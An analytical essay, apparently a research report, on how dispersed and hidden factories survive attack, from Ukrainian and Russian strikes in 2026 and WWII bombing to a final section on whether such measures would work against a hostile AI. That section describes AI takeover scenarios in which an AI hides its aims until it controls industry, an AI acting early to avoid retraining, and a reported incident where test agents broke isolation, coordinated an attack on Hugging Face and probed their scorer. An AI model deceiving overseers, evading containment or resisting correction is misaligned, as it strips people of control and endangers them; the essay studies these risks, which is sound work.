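The first claim comes from *Russia Strikes Deep in Kiev Region, Obliterating Flamingo Rocket Chemical Plant* (2026) and the 7 October claim from *Russia Targets Ukrainian Missile and Drone Production Across Seven Regions* (2026), both published by Sputnik, which the Russian state owns. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta took the 3 October claim from the state news agency TASS, which attributed it to the pro-Russian "underground" in Ukraine. The Russian site Life.ru reported the later October strikes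 and noted that nobody had independently confirmed all the hits.

The claims do not fit together well. If Fire Point had practically ceased to exist by 3 October, the ministry would hardly have needed to attack its suppliers in seven regions four days later. Later that month, the ministry claimed to have hit a drone workshop it had already claimed to hit on 7 October, so either the first strike left the workshop usable or the second targeted a building that no longer mattered. Life.ru's November report describes the newest target as a place where workers were assembling missiles and preparing them for launch. The ministry did not disclose the damage.

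The unnamed source also presented the scattered workshops as a sign of collapse, but the company was already working that way before the autumn attacks began. Terekh, who said it had no other choice, had described a network of 90 sites in the summer. The source's claim that scattering the work has slowed production and raised costs is more believable, because Ukrainian firms say much the same.

In Sputnik's *Russia Knocks Out Ukraine’s Flamingo Missiles by Disrupting Production Chain* (2026), the Russian commentator Yury Knutov explained the attacks of 7 October by saying that an army that destroys factories and stores does not have to hunt down every launcher. But he also claimed that European companies make many of the components to Fire Point's specifications. If that is true, strikes inside Ukraine cannot have knocked out the whole chain. By contrast, Terekh says Fire Point makes as much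 as possible itself. She too has a motive, since she is selling weapons to governments that want a secure supply.

Fire Point probably lost buildings, materials and some output that autumn, but the evidence does not show that Russia put it out of business. Attacking many sites at once was still a sound way to fight a dispersed firm, because duplicate sites cannot replace one another if they are all knocked out together.

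Losses at large single sites are better documented than losses at small workshops. Mukhina (2026), in *Russian strikes close plant of Ukraine's biggest aid backer*, reports that Russian strikes shut a German-invested car-wiring factory and put 3,600 jobs at risk. DSnews, a Ukrainian news site, reports that several strikes on 10 and 11 October destroyed a lubricants plant. These cases support firms' decisions not to build large factories, but a company can't hide losses of this size, while the owner of a secret workshop with thirty employees has good reason to keep quiet about a missile strike. The managers who gave interviews also ran firms that had survived.

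### What scattered firms still share

A shortage of one part can stop ninety workshops at once if they all need it. In February 2026 the drone maker SkyFall told Ukrainska Pravda that it aimed to make its Vampire bomber without imports by the end of the year (*Vampire bomber drones to be entirely produced in Ukraine by year's end*, 2026), so it must still have been importing some parts. Fire Point has a bottleneck in the seeker, the sensor that guides an interceptor missile to its target. The company says it could make at least 2,000 interceptors a year, but only if its three seeker developers, two of them European, can supply enough.

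Dispersed workshops also depend on a shared electricity supply. The Russian ministry said the two substations it claimed to have hit in October powered arms plants. A workshop can run on a generator for a while, though this is easier for drone assembly than for furnaces or presses.

Trained people are scarcer than production space, because each duplicate site needs its own crew and the joint ventures abroad draw on the same Ukrainian specialists. Achi said he found it hard to sleep because tens of his people were working under constant threat. Terekh had to break off her interview to shelter from a ballistic missile with a flight time of about two minutes.

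A lack of money may have limited missile output in 2026 more than any of these. Fire Point had the capacity to build seven Flamingos a day, but Terekh said orders had stayed well below that while Ukraine waited for a European Union loan. She has an incentive to blame a late loan rather than Russian bombs or her own company, but Trypillian also names uneven funding and the lack of long-term orders as the industry's main problem, which makes her explanation more credible.

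### Russia's large plants

Russia has kept much of its arms production in big factories. The best-known is the drone complex at Alabuga in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 km from Ukraine, which builds long-range attack drones based on the Iranian Shahed. Ukrainian drones first struck the area in April 2024, but the complex was still expanding in 2026.

Russia launches too many drones for its drone production to have collapsed. Ukraine's General Staff counted 6,473 Shahed-family drones in October 2026, or more than 200 a day, according to the Ukrainian site Glavnoe. Russia can launch stored drones for a time, but it could hardly sustain that rate without large factories.

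Missile production is more exposed because it relies on a few plants. NV (2026), a Ukrainian news outlet, asked military analysts which firms mattered most for Russian ballistic missiles, and they named five. In October Ukraine attacked several of the suppliers. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces' October strikes targeted Russia's missile program* gives the General Staff's claims:

| Date in October 2026 | Target | Product | Claimed result |
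|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Redkino research plant | Fuel components for cruise missiles | Infrastructure hit |
| 23 | Proton-Elektrotex, Orel | Electronics for missiles and air defence | Main chip workshop destroyed |
| 24 and 26 | Three synthetic rubber plants, including Tolyattikauchuk | Material for solid rocket fuel | Production facilities hit |
| 25 and 26 | Energia, Yelets | Batteries for guided bombs and missiles | Plant hit |
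| 31 | Kamensky plant, Rostov region | Solid rocket fuel | Four workshops and a warehouse damaged |

A month earlier, Ukraine said it had struck an optics and electronics plant at Azov (Goncharova, 2026, *Ukraine strikes Russian defense plant producing missile components, General Staff says*).

Satellite images support a few of these claims. Militarnyi's *Strike on Tolyattikauchuk Damages Production of Rocket Fuel Feedstock* (2026) identifies damage to at least two facilities linked to isobutylene, a raw material for the rubber. The clearest case is the ballistic missile plant at Votkinsk, in Udmurtia. Flamingo missiles hit its electroplating and stamping workshop in February 2026, and a later image in UA.News' *In Russia, a factory workshop damaged by the Ukrainian Armed Forces* shows only cleared ground where the building stood. The image proves that the plant lost a workshop, but not how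 many missiles Russia failed to build, since the plant may have saved the machines and moved them elsewhere, as German firms did.

The General Staff calls Energia the only maker of batteries for the modules that steer Russian glide bombs. If so, it is the kind of target the Americans hoped to find in the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt. Germany coped with the loss of bearings by using stocks, substitutes and imports, and Russia may be able to do the same with batteries. But the Americans waited almost two months before bombing Schweinfurt again, while Ukraine says it hit Energia twice within two days. The effect on Russian output will depend on how long Ukraine can keep striking the plant.

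### When air defence does better than dispersal

Russia's big plants have survived partly because Ukraine's attacks have been lighter than Russia's. UNITED24 Media's *From $100 Million Fighter Jets to Missile Factories* counts 30 Russian military targets that Ukraine struck in October, including airfields and a radar. Ukrainian air defence destroyed 4,859 of the 6,473 Shahed-type drones that Russia launched that month, or three quarters. That left about 50 a day, on top of any missiles. Some of these drones must have missed or crashed, but there were enough to attack all 90 of Fire Point's sites within days if Russia knew where they were, so dispersal in Ukraine depends on concealment.

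The example from the first section, again with invented numbers, shows how air defence changes the choice between one plant and dispersed sites. The plant worked for 60 days between hits and took 30 days to repair. Ten interchangeable sites replaced it, and splitting the work among them lost 20% of output.

| Strikes launched | Share that air defence stops | One plant | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
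| As before | None | 67% | 76% |
| As before | Three quarters | 89% | 79% |
| Ten times as many | Three quarters | 44% | 71% |

A country does better to keep production in one plant when its air defence is good and attacks are few, and to split it up when attacks multiply. So Russia may have been right to enlarge Alabuga, and Ukrainian firms right to do without the huge factory that Achi would love. The table slightly overstates the advantage of dispersal, because scattered sites are harder to defend.

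Air defence can also get worse quickly. The General Staff says that Ukraine stopped 89% of ordinary Shaheds in October but only 66% of the faster jet-powered ones. Together with the overall interception rate, those figures imply that about three in five were already jet-powered. If all of them had been, roughly a third more drones would have got through.

Territorial depth gives a defender more time to shoot down incoming weapons, and Russia has far more of it than Ukraine. Davyd Aloian, deputy secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, told Business Insider that the Baltic states have too little space to scatter and hide their factories, and suggested that small countries could spread production across borders. But depth offers less protection as weapons gain range. UNITED24 Media reports that a Ukrainian drone has flown nearly 2,000 km and hit its target. Chelyabinsk,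 which German bombers could not reach in 1941, is about 1,800 km from Kharkiv.

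## Hiding factories from reconnaissance, then and now

To stop a hidden factory, an attacker must find the site, identify what it makes, judge whether the product matters, and strike. The attacker must then assess the damage to know whether to strike again. An attacker who succeeds at each of the first four steps 80% of the time completes all four only 41% of the time, so a defender can gain a lot by spoiling just one.

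Allied target folders in the Second World War contained much the same information. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, a typical folder gave a plant's position and nearby landmarks, the work done in each building, the latest estimate of output, the plant's links with other plants, and an interpretation of the photographs taken after each raid. From the summer of 1943, a group of British and American officers, the Jockey Committee, met weekly to rank the aircraft targets.

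### Finding the site

Camouflage did little to hide large plants that the Allies already knew about. Before the war, British and American magazines had described the capacity of German aircraft factories, and in February 1939 the Saturday Evening Post published an article covering Heinkel's plant at Oranienburg. Focke-Wulf camouflaged its buildings carefully, but the field team whose report RyanCrierie transcribed found that Allied intelligence had identified most of them correctly. The most common mistake, confusing final assembly hangars with flight hangars, made little difference.

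New sites in unlikely places did much better. The Hermann Göring research institute near Brunswick had wind tunnels, engine laboratories and libraries in the forest around an airfield. Nobody bombed it during the war, although the Survey lists 16 American attacks on three airframe plants in Brunswick.

Messerschmitt's forest factories also escaped bombing, although the Survey lists American attacks on Me 262 targets at Leipheim and Schwäbisch Hall, and both places had forest factories nearby. The Allies seem to have linked the right districts to the Me 262, but that was not enough to hit the wooden sheds under the trees.

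Ordinary buildings could also escape attack. A plant at Frankenberg, 40 miles from Kassel, made wing panels for the FW 190 fighter and was never bombed, while the Eighth Air Force attacked Fieseler's two plants in Kassel five times in all. This is weaker evidence for concealment than the forest factories, because the Allies may have known about Frankenberg and preferred other targets.

Decoys worked best at night. British crews lit large fires in open country outside towns after a raid had begun, so that later bombers would aim at them. The Germans built a dummy of the Krupp steelworks in the hills south of Essen, with lights to imitate furnaces and trains. It drew bombs for a time, but became much less useful in 1943, when British aircraft began marking targets by radio navigation and no longer had to recognise Essen by eye.

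### What the site makes, and whether it matters

The Allies knew that the First Naval Air Depot, north-east of Tokyo, repaired aircraft, but not that it also built them. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that the depot had made 600 Baka suicide aircraft, about 80% of the total for one model. Raiders attacked the depot five times in 1945, but aimed mainly at the neighbouring airfield and seaplane base. Repair work disguised the production well, even if nobody intended it to, because a repair depot and a factory both have workshops, stores and aircraft standing outside.

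Focke-Wulf's production control centre at Sommerfeld did not appear in the Allied files. It planned the work of a company with dozens of sites, but it made no aircraft, so a photograph would have shown little.

The Jockey Committee knew too little about German propeller plants to rank them high on its target list, even though they were probably a bottleneck. There were very few of them, and the heavy presses they used had little spare capacity. The Survey's record for the Eighth Air Force lists only one attack on a target the Survey classed as a propeller plant.

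Engine plants were much easier to find. Speer told the Survey that if the Allies had bombed the few big engine factories first, "we would have been finished". Werner, the head of the engine committee, agreed that losing the engine industry would have stopped aircraft production more surely, but he thought the 500-pound bombs were too light to destroy it. Werner knew the factories better than Speer did, so choosing the right targets first might not have been enough.

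Allied estimates of output were wrong in both directions:

| What the Allies estimated | Estimate | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| All German aircraft, 1944 | 22,440 | 39,807 |
| Sonia reconnaissance aircraft from the Tachikawa army arsenal, in total | 1,068 | 913 |
| Grace bombers from the Omura naval depot, per month in 1945 | 10 | 4 at most |

The estimate for Germany missed more than 40% of the aircraft. The Survey attributes this to misread photographs and unreliable informants, and says that after the dispersal of 1944 the Allies could seldom identify more than the main outlines of any company's network. The estimates for Japan concern single products at known plants, which were easier to track.

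### Bombing the old address

Allied intelligence never found out that the Tachikawa arsenal had moved its engine works to Kanazawa. Twenty-nine B-29s dropped 169 tons of bombs on the old arsenal in June 1945, after most of it had dispersed.

No bombs fell on the Kanazawa works, but its output suffered badly because the managers expected an attack and scattered the machines again, to 35 sites. Hiding a factory brings its full benefit only if the managers believe the factory is hidden, and they usually have no way of knowing whether it is.

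At Omura, workers assembled bombers in sheds under the skeletons of buildings that American bombs had wrecked. From the air, the site must have been hard to distinguish from an abandoned ruin. But the disguise protected very little, because the depot never recovered from the raid.

### How the Allies found Peenemünde

The Allies gained much from combining sources, as they did in the case of Peenemünde, Germany's rocket centre on the Baltic. In November 1939 an anonymous German sent British diplomats in Oslo a letter that named Peenemünde as a weapons testing site. Many officials suspected a hoax, and the letter led to no attack. In March 1943 British intelligence secretly recorded two captured German generals talking about rockets. Photographs taken that spring and summer showed large rockets at Peenemünde, and British bombers attacked in August.

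None of these sources alone would have justified the raid. The letter could have been a trick, the generals had not fully described the weapon, and earlier photographs had shown large constructions that nobody could explain. *Piercing the Fog*, a history of American air intelligence, describes the war as a turning point for intelligence from signals, photographs and human sources.

### What sensors can see now

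In 1944, getting a useful photograph of a German town required clear weather and a pilot who returned safely. The Survey thought low-level flights would have found more of the dispersed plants, but fighters and anti-aircraft guns usually made them impractical. Commercial satellites now photograph most of the world's land about once a day, in enough detail to show a large new building or a clearing in a forest. Other commercial satellites can show objects about 30 centimetres across, but they don't cover everywhere every day.

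Radar satellites send out their own signal, so they work at night and through cloud. Analysts can compare images from two passes to detect disturbed ground and fresh vehicle tracks, which may lead them to a tunnel entrance. But radar images don't show what people are making under a metal roof or inside a hill.

Thermal cameras can pick out a foundry or a forge because it is hotter than the buildings around it. They are much less useful for finding a room where thirty people assemble drones, since it gives off about as much heat as an office.

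Drones with live video have changed how quickly attackers can strike a factory and check the results more than they have changed what attackers can see. In the 1940s, days or weeks could pass between a photograph and a raid. A drone operator can now watch a building, call in a strike within minutes and stay to see whether trucks still arrive the next morning. But a camera outside still can't show whether the machines in a wrecked workshop survived, as at Votkinsk.

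Data about people and goods may now be more dangerous to a hidden factory than pictures of it. Location data from mobile phones can show that the same forty people spend every working day in a supposedly empty warehouse. In 2017 the exercise app Strava published a map of its users' routes that showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan where soldiers went running. Ships broadcast their positions, and customs records can show who imported which motors and chips.

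Software can combine all this and check every building in a country, which no staff of photo interpreters could have done. Published tests of image recognition are a poor guide to how well it would find hidden workshops. They mostly involve objects with a distinctive shape, such as ships, aircraft and tanks, while a workshop in a row of garages looks like the other garages. The test pictures also contain far more of the target objects than a real landscape does.

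### Why a good detector raises so many false alarms

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 buildings, 1,000 of which are hidden workshops, and a detector finds 90% of the workshops and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. These numbers are invented, and the detector is probably better than any real one.

The detector correctly flags 900 workshops, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 buildings, which is 9,990. Only about one in twelve of its 10,890 flags is a workshop. The detector is rarely wrong about any one building, but most of its flags are false because ordinary buildings far outnumber workshops.

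A second source with the same error rates makes the flags far more reliable if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the attacker accepts only the buildings that both sources flag, 810 workshops remain (90% of 900) and about 100 other buildings (1% of 9,990). Nearly nine flags in ten are now correct, but the attacker misses 190 workshops instead of 100.

In practice two sources often make the same mistakes. Like a hidden factory, a furniture workshop has tools, deliveries and staff who come every morning, so it could fool both a thermal camera and a search of phone data. The third row of the table assumes that half the buildings that wrongly set off the first detector also set off the second.

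| What the attacker uses | Workshops flagged | Other buildings flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Two independent sources that must agree | 810 | about 100 | 89% |
| Two sources that share half their false alarms | 810 | about 5,000 | 14% |
| Two independent sources, with 5,000 decoys added | 810 | about 4,150 | 16% |
| One detector, used only on 1,000 buildings linked to a known plant | 90 | 9 | 91% |

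The defender has built the decoys in the fourth row to fool both sources, so they are as likely as real workshops to set off each one, and they cancel most of the benefit of the second. Fooling both is harder than what was needed in 1941, when a decoy had to fool only a tired airman at night. A decoy workshop today might need a heater, a few switched-on phones and a van that visits twice a day, all kept up for months.

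In the last row, the attacker uses supply data, following trucks from a known assembly plant to 1,000 buildings, 100 of which are workshops. One building in ten is then a real target, instead of one in a thousand, and a single detector is right 91% of the time. Allied target folders were supposed to record supply links like these, but the Allies recognised only late in the war that a few foundries made vital castings for German jet engines. With delivery records, they might have found those foundries by working backwards from the engine plants.

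### What hiding still costs the attacker

False alarms cost money whether the attacker bombs every flagged building or sends someone to look first. An attacker using the single detector would spend about $670,000 for each workshop destroyed if it sent one $55,000 drone, the price of Ukraine's FP-1, to each flagged building and every drone hit. With two independent sources it would spend about $62,000, but the decoys would raise that to about $340,000, which may be more than a small workshop is worth.

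Moving is another way to waste the attacker's effort. If workshops move at random times, the share still at the address when the strike arrives is

e^(−*d*/*m*)

where *d* is the delay between finding the workshop and hitting it, and *m* is the average time it stays in one place. With a stay of 60 days and a delay of 30, 61% of the workshops are still there. If live video cuts the delay to a day, the share rises to 98%. To get it back down to 61%, the workshops would have to move every two days, and they would hardly produce anything.

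Frequent moves probably protect a factory less than they once did if the attacker can watch and strike continuously. They can still work when the attacker is slow to confirm a target, as it often is when the first evidence is a customs record several months old. They are practical only for light work, because a team can load soldering benches into a van in a morning, but not a forging press.

Small size and ordinary surroundings therefore seem to hide factories better than camouflage does now, especially factories that make products like drones. Ukrainian firms that put a few dozen people in each of several buildings are using both. Foundries, explosives works and large rocket-motor plants are much harder to hide because they are hot, dangerous or big.

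This arithmetic doesn't apply if the attacker gets a list of addresses. In 1944 a spy who wanted the machine-tool inventory that helped Sorau recover would have had to get into an office to copy it. A firm with ninety sites must also keep records of where to send parts and wages, and today those records are almost certainly on a computer.

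## Whether relocation and dispersal would work against a hostile AI

No AI has waged war on a country's industry, so nobody knows from experience whether relocation and dispersal would work against one. Three works from 2025 and 2026 address related questions, but none is about moving factories.

A team at RAND, an American research organization, set out to show that AI could not wipe out humanity, expecting to find people too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team came to believe that humanity would survive a nuclear war, but could not rule out extinction through a pandemic or deliberate heating of the planet. It concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the goal of extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while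 hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people.

Stopping industry is much easier than wiping out humanity. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But 800,000 people scattered around the world could not keep steelworks, mines and power stations running. Dispersal therefore protects humanity much better than it protects industry.

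*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has an ending in which AI takes over almost without fighting. People give it factories because it runs them well, and it kills the people once it no longer needs them.

How soon an AI could stop needing people depends partly on how fast machines could build more machines. Damon Binder, a physicist who works on pandemic preparedness, used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could grow if labour cost nothing. According to *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, from the research group Forethought, he found that such an economy could double in size in roughly a year.

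### Three attackers

How well industry would survive depends on what the AI controls. It might be able to act only through computer networks, it might also command existing weapons, or it might have its own factories and machines. The table gives a rough judgement of how far the conditions that helped factories survive in the past would hold in each case.

| What helped in the past | AI limited to networks | AI that also commands existing weapons | AI with its own factories |
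|---|---|---|---|
| A region out of reach | Only plants cut off from the network | Some, if its weapons are short-range | Fewer each year |
| Time to adapt | Little warning, but often quick repairs | Little before the first strikes, more if stocks run down | Possibly years, but the AI grows meanwhile |
| An attacker short of weapons | No, since it can repeat attacks cheaply | Yes, while people control resupply | Only at first |
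| An attacker short of information | Only about what is not on a computer | The same | The same, and less as its machines spread |
| Secure supplies | Weak where suppliers share software | Weak where suppliers are few | Weak, since the AI competes for materials |
| Willing workers | Probably | Probably, though under fire | Doubtful if the AI pays better |
| A government able to give orders | Only with separate communications | The same, if its leaders survive | Doubtful if officials rely on the AI |

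### An AI limited to computer networks

Chelyabinsk was safe in 1941 because German bombers could not fly that far. An AI that works through networks can reach a connected plant there as easily as one next door, so moving the plant does not protect it. A factory that keeps its own drawings, stock lists and machine controls, with no link to the outside, is out of reach unless somebody brings the AI's software inside. Like evacuation, disconnecting a plant reduces output while the staff learn to work without the systems they used to share.

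Dispersal could make a factory easier to disrupt, because ten sites have to exchange far more messages about parts, deliveries and design changes than one, and most of those messages now travel by network. In 1941 the locomotive works at Kolomna tracked its trains through representatives at the stations, and the German Fighter Staff used couriers for urgent parts. Both would still work, but they would be slow for a company with 90 sites.

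*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, describes four exercises on how a government might respond to such an attack. Officials, former officials and analysts played the American president's security advisers. They faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

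The players could not settle on a response before they knew who was responsible. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and prepared to confront it around Taiwan, but they wanted China's help in locking down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. They did not think their country could do both. Stalin's State Defence Committee did not have this problem because it knew Germany was attacking.

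The players also thought the American government was poor at shutting down compromised machines, because it would need help from the companies that make and run them, some of which are foreign. They wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure in place before a crisis. The players were experienced, but the exercises are not evidence of what an AI can do, because the organizers wrote the attack into the scenario.

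Tests of real systems give some evidence of how well an AI could attack computer networks. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. The testers told it to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that they estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed the task in three of ten attempts and that no earlier model had completed it. It failed on a simulated industrial control system, though it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part.

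Soon after that failure, a model in AISI's tests completed the industrial attack in three of ten attempts and the company network in six, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the institute had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and another new model then did much better than that trend predicted.

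These networks had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The tests also do not show how long a real plant would stay shut. Staff might restore their computers in a day, or they might need months to replace damaged machinery.

In July 2026, AI agents coordinated without permission while OpenAI, another American developer, was testing them on hacking tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their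 own tasks to gather information for the others.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator's personal view published in Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot". The attack weakens the hope that many AI agents would get in one another's way. The agents' isolation failed because they all drew on the same software store, much as scattered factories can fail together when they share a supplier. But METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They were not trying to stop anyone's production or seize power, and they never had to move fuel, replace a lost weapon or survive a counter-attack. The incident therefore shows something about how AI agents coordinate but little about how they would fight a physical war.

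### An AI that commands existing weapons

Past wars are the best guide to an AI that has taken control of a country's missiles and drones. The AI would start with a limited stock and would depend on people to load, fuel and repair the weapons and to make new ones. Unless it could deceive or persuade enough of them to keep working, its attacks would weaken as the stock ran down. Ukraine has faced a harder problem in this respect, because Russian factories keep replacing what Russia fires.

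The opening attack could still be far heavier than anything in the earlier examples. The model in the first section had a plant that worked for 60 days between strikes and took 30 days to repair. With ten times as many strikes, it would work for only six days between them:

6 / (6 + 30) = 17% of the time

Ten interchangeable sites would produce 53% of capacity after the 20% loss from inefficiency. If each site instead carried out a different stage, with no stocks or duplicates, the ten would produce about 1%.

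Two factories for each stage, each able to meet the whole need, would bring output back to 53%. Strikes would hit each factory every 120 days, so each would work 80% of the time and both factories for a stage would be out of action together 4% of the time. Three factories for each stage would bring output to 78%.

All of this assumes that the strikes are unrelated. An attacker with a list of the sites would do better to hit all the factories for one stage on the same day. The last column of the table shows the result if the attacker times the same number of strikes this way and each factory still takes 30 days to recover.

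| Arrangement | Strikes as before | Ten times as many, unrelated | Ten times as many, timed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plant | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Ten interchangeable sites | 76% | 53% | 53% |
| Ten stages, one site each | 49% | 1% | No duplicates to hit together |
| Ten stages, two sites each | 80% | 53% | 9% |
| Ten stages, three sites each | 80% | 78% | 17% |

The timing of attacks doesn't change the average output of interchangeable sites, because each one makes the whole product whether or not the others are working. But well-timed attacks might stop all ten at once and leave the army without supplies for a month. For a product made in stages, they remove most of the benefit of having duplicate sites.

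Real strikes would be related for other reasons too. One hit on a power station can stop every site it serves. Sites that use the same control software share its flaws, which matters if the AI also attacks through networks. The attacker can also learn from one strike how to make the next more effective. The most serious danger, described at the end of the previous section, is that firms keep their lists of sites on computers.

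In the formula, output depends only on the ratio of strikes to repairs, so a defender who cut a plant's repair time from 30 days to three would cancel out the tenfold increase in strikes, and the plant would work two thirds of the time again. The Germans repaired the machine shop at Sorau that quickly, but ten times as many strikes would probably wear out most plants, as repeated raids wore out Leuna.

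### An AI with its own factories

Time usually helped the defender against armies and bombers. Soviet industry recovered once its machines had reached the Urals, and the German advance ended. But if an AI's factories can build more factories, the AI gets stronger while its opponents are moving theirs.

How much time they would have depends on how fast the AI's output grows. Suppose an AI's factories start with 1% of the output of human industry, and human industry stays the same size. If the AI's output doubles every year, as Binder thinks possible, it catches up in less than seven years. If it doubles every three years, catching up takes about twenty.

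Robot production now doubles roughly every three years, averaged across all types, according to *How fast could robot production scale up?* by the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch argues that output can't rise much faster until new factories open. It also identifies a bottleneck in precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a robot's joint slowly and accurately. Current supplies would allow about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, some thirty times present production, though Epoch expects this limit to rise.

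In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028. A year's output at that rate would be 24 times Epoch's yearly limit for humanoids, although many of the scenario's robots would be of other kinds and an advanced AI might design joints that don't need these gears. *AI 2027* points out that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison is weak because the factory buys its steel, glass and electronics from firms that it does not have to reproduce. Binder's method is better on this point because input-output tables include the suppliers.

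His estimate still assumes free labour, which would require machines that can do nearly everything people do. Moorhouse, who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum (*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, 2026), comments that Binder has shown that such growth is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. That seems fair. Robot production today is better evidence for the first few years, when the AI would still be using factories that people designed.

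Relocation would gain only limited time against this attacker. In *AI 2027* the machines fill special economic zones, then parts of the ocean, then the prairies and icecaps. A factory that moved away from them would have to move again unless its owners used the time to stop the AI from growing.

### Why industry might hold

The strongest reason for optimism is that AI today depends on human industry. It runs on chips made by a long chain of factories, in buildings that need power and maintenance. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND study's conclusion that if enough people died, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down". An AI that still depended on human industry would destroy its own supplies if it destroyed power stations and chip plants. It might still shut down only the arms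 factories, but these share electricity, metals and railways with the rest of industry.

The word "currently" in that quotation is important, since the argument gets weaker with every job that robots learn to do.

Defenders could also strike back. Data centres are large and fixed and need a lot of electricity, and an AI's first factories would have bottlenecks, as other factories do. Players in the exercises by Smith and colleagues wanted to isolate suspect data centres, among other steps, whoever was behind the attack. But software is much easier to disperse than a factory. An AI with copies of itself in many countries has something like a duplicate plant in each, as long as it can find enough chips there.

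*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options against an AI that has spread around the world like this: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools built to fight the rogue one. A pulse or a shutdown would also stop many of the factories the defenders were trying to save, so a country whose plants could run without the internet would have more freedom to act.

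Governments might hope to strike an AI project before it became dangerous. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider a world in which countries use sabotage and threats of sabotage to slow AI development. They judge that this carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and want governments to build the ability to halt dangerous AI work and to prepare for international agreements.

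Ukraine's basement drone workshops give some reason to hope that people could keep making simple weapons, because an AI would have to find thousands of these workshops. But the workshops would need motors, batteries and chips from far fewer suppliers. Ukraine also receives parts and money from allies abroad, while in a worldwide conflict with an AI there might be no safe country to import from.

Defenders would have AI systems too, and AISI notes that the skills it measured can greatly improve network defence as well as attack. But these systems would help only if they were loyal to the defenders. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the American and Chinese AIs are disloyal and secretly make a deal with each other.

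### Why it might not

The main objection to everything above is that a capable AI might never attack a factory that people still controlled. In *AI 2027* the AI could attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug". Instead it gives good advice, does favours for politicians and follows the rules nearly all the time. By 2030 it has most of the world's industry and faces no rival.

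In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI gets the factories because America and China each come to fear the other's weapons and set up zones where AI plans production and normal regulations do not apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs come for the high pay and build the plants under the AI's instructions. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this with the Second World War, when governments turned car factories over to aircraft and tanks, except that most of the new capacity goes into building still more capacity.

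None of the four old methods would work against an AI that owns the factories. Stalin could order factories east on the second day of the war because he knew who the enemy was and where its army stood. In the scenario, officials never have that knowledge, and those who might give the order rely on the AI for advice. The workers also have little reason to resist, because the AI offers them very good wages and later offers everyone a generous income. Germany offered Soviet citizens almost nothing for changing sides.

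When the AI attacks, it kills nearly everyone and leaves the factories standing. Scattering or burying the factories would not help, because almost nobody would be left to work in them. An AI that still needed people could not do this, so both sides of the argument depend on how soon machines could run an industrial economy alone.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also assume that the AI thinks far faster than its opponents, getting through the equivalent of a century of thought in the first half of 2028. At that rate, the 57 days that three Moscow tank plants needed to move and finish their first tank would have given it about 31 years to plan a response. That figure exaggerates its advantage in a physical war, because it would still have to wait for steel, concrete and new weapons. Faster thinking would help most in choosing targets and attacking through networks, where most of the work is thinking.

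The scenario happens only if the AI hides its aims for years, the people who suspect it fail to convince anyone, and it feels safe enough to wait. An AI that expected its developers to replace or retrain it within months might act early, while it was still short of machines and dependent on people, and the historical methods would then be much more useful. The July incident shows that present agents do not always wait until they can avoid being caught, but those agents were cheating on a test, and a more capable AI might be more patient.

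The RAND study and the scenario disagree less than they seem to. Vermeer says that an AI would need control of physical systems, human help and independence from human maintenance, and that getting them would be immensely difficult. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, people hand over all three voluntarily. Vermeer accepts that somebody could create an AI with the necessary abilities, perhaps by accident.

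Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing in resilience immediately to limit what an AI could attack. The history of factories supports starting early, since Castle Bromwich and the Nordhausen tunnels were useful only because work on them began long before they were needed.

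The most useful preparations would probably be duplicate plants for the worst bottlenecks, stocks of parts, and machines that staff can run without a network. These would help most against an AI that could attack only through computer networks, and less against one that had captured weapons. They would do little against an AI that had already bought the plants, unless governments also tracked who controls essential production.
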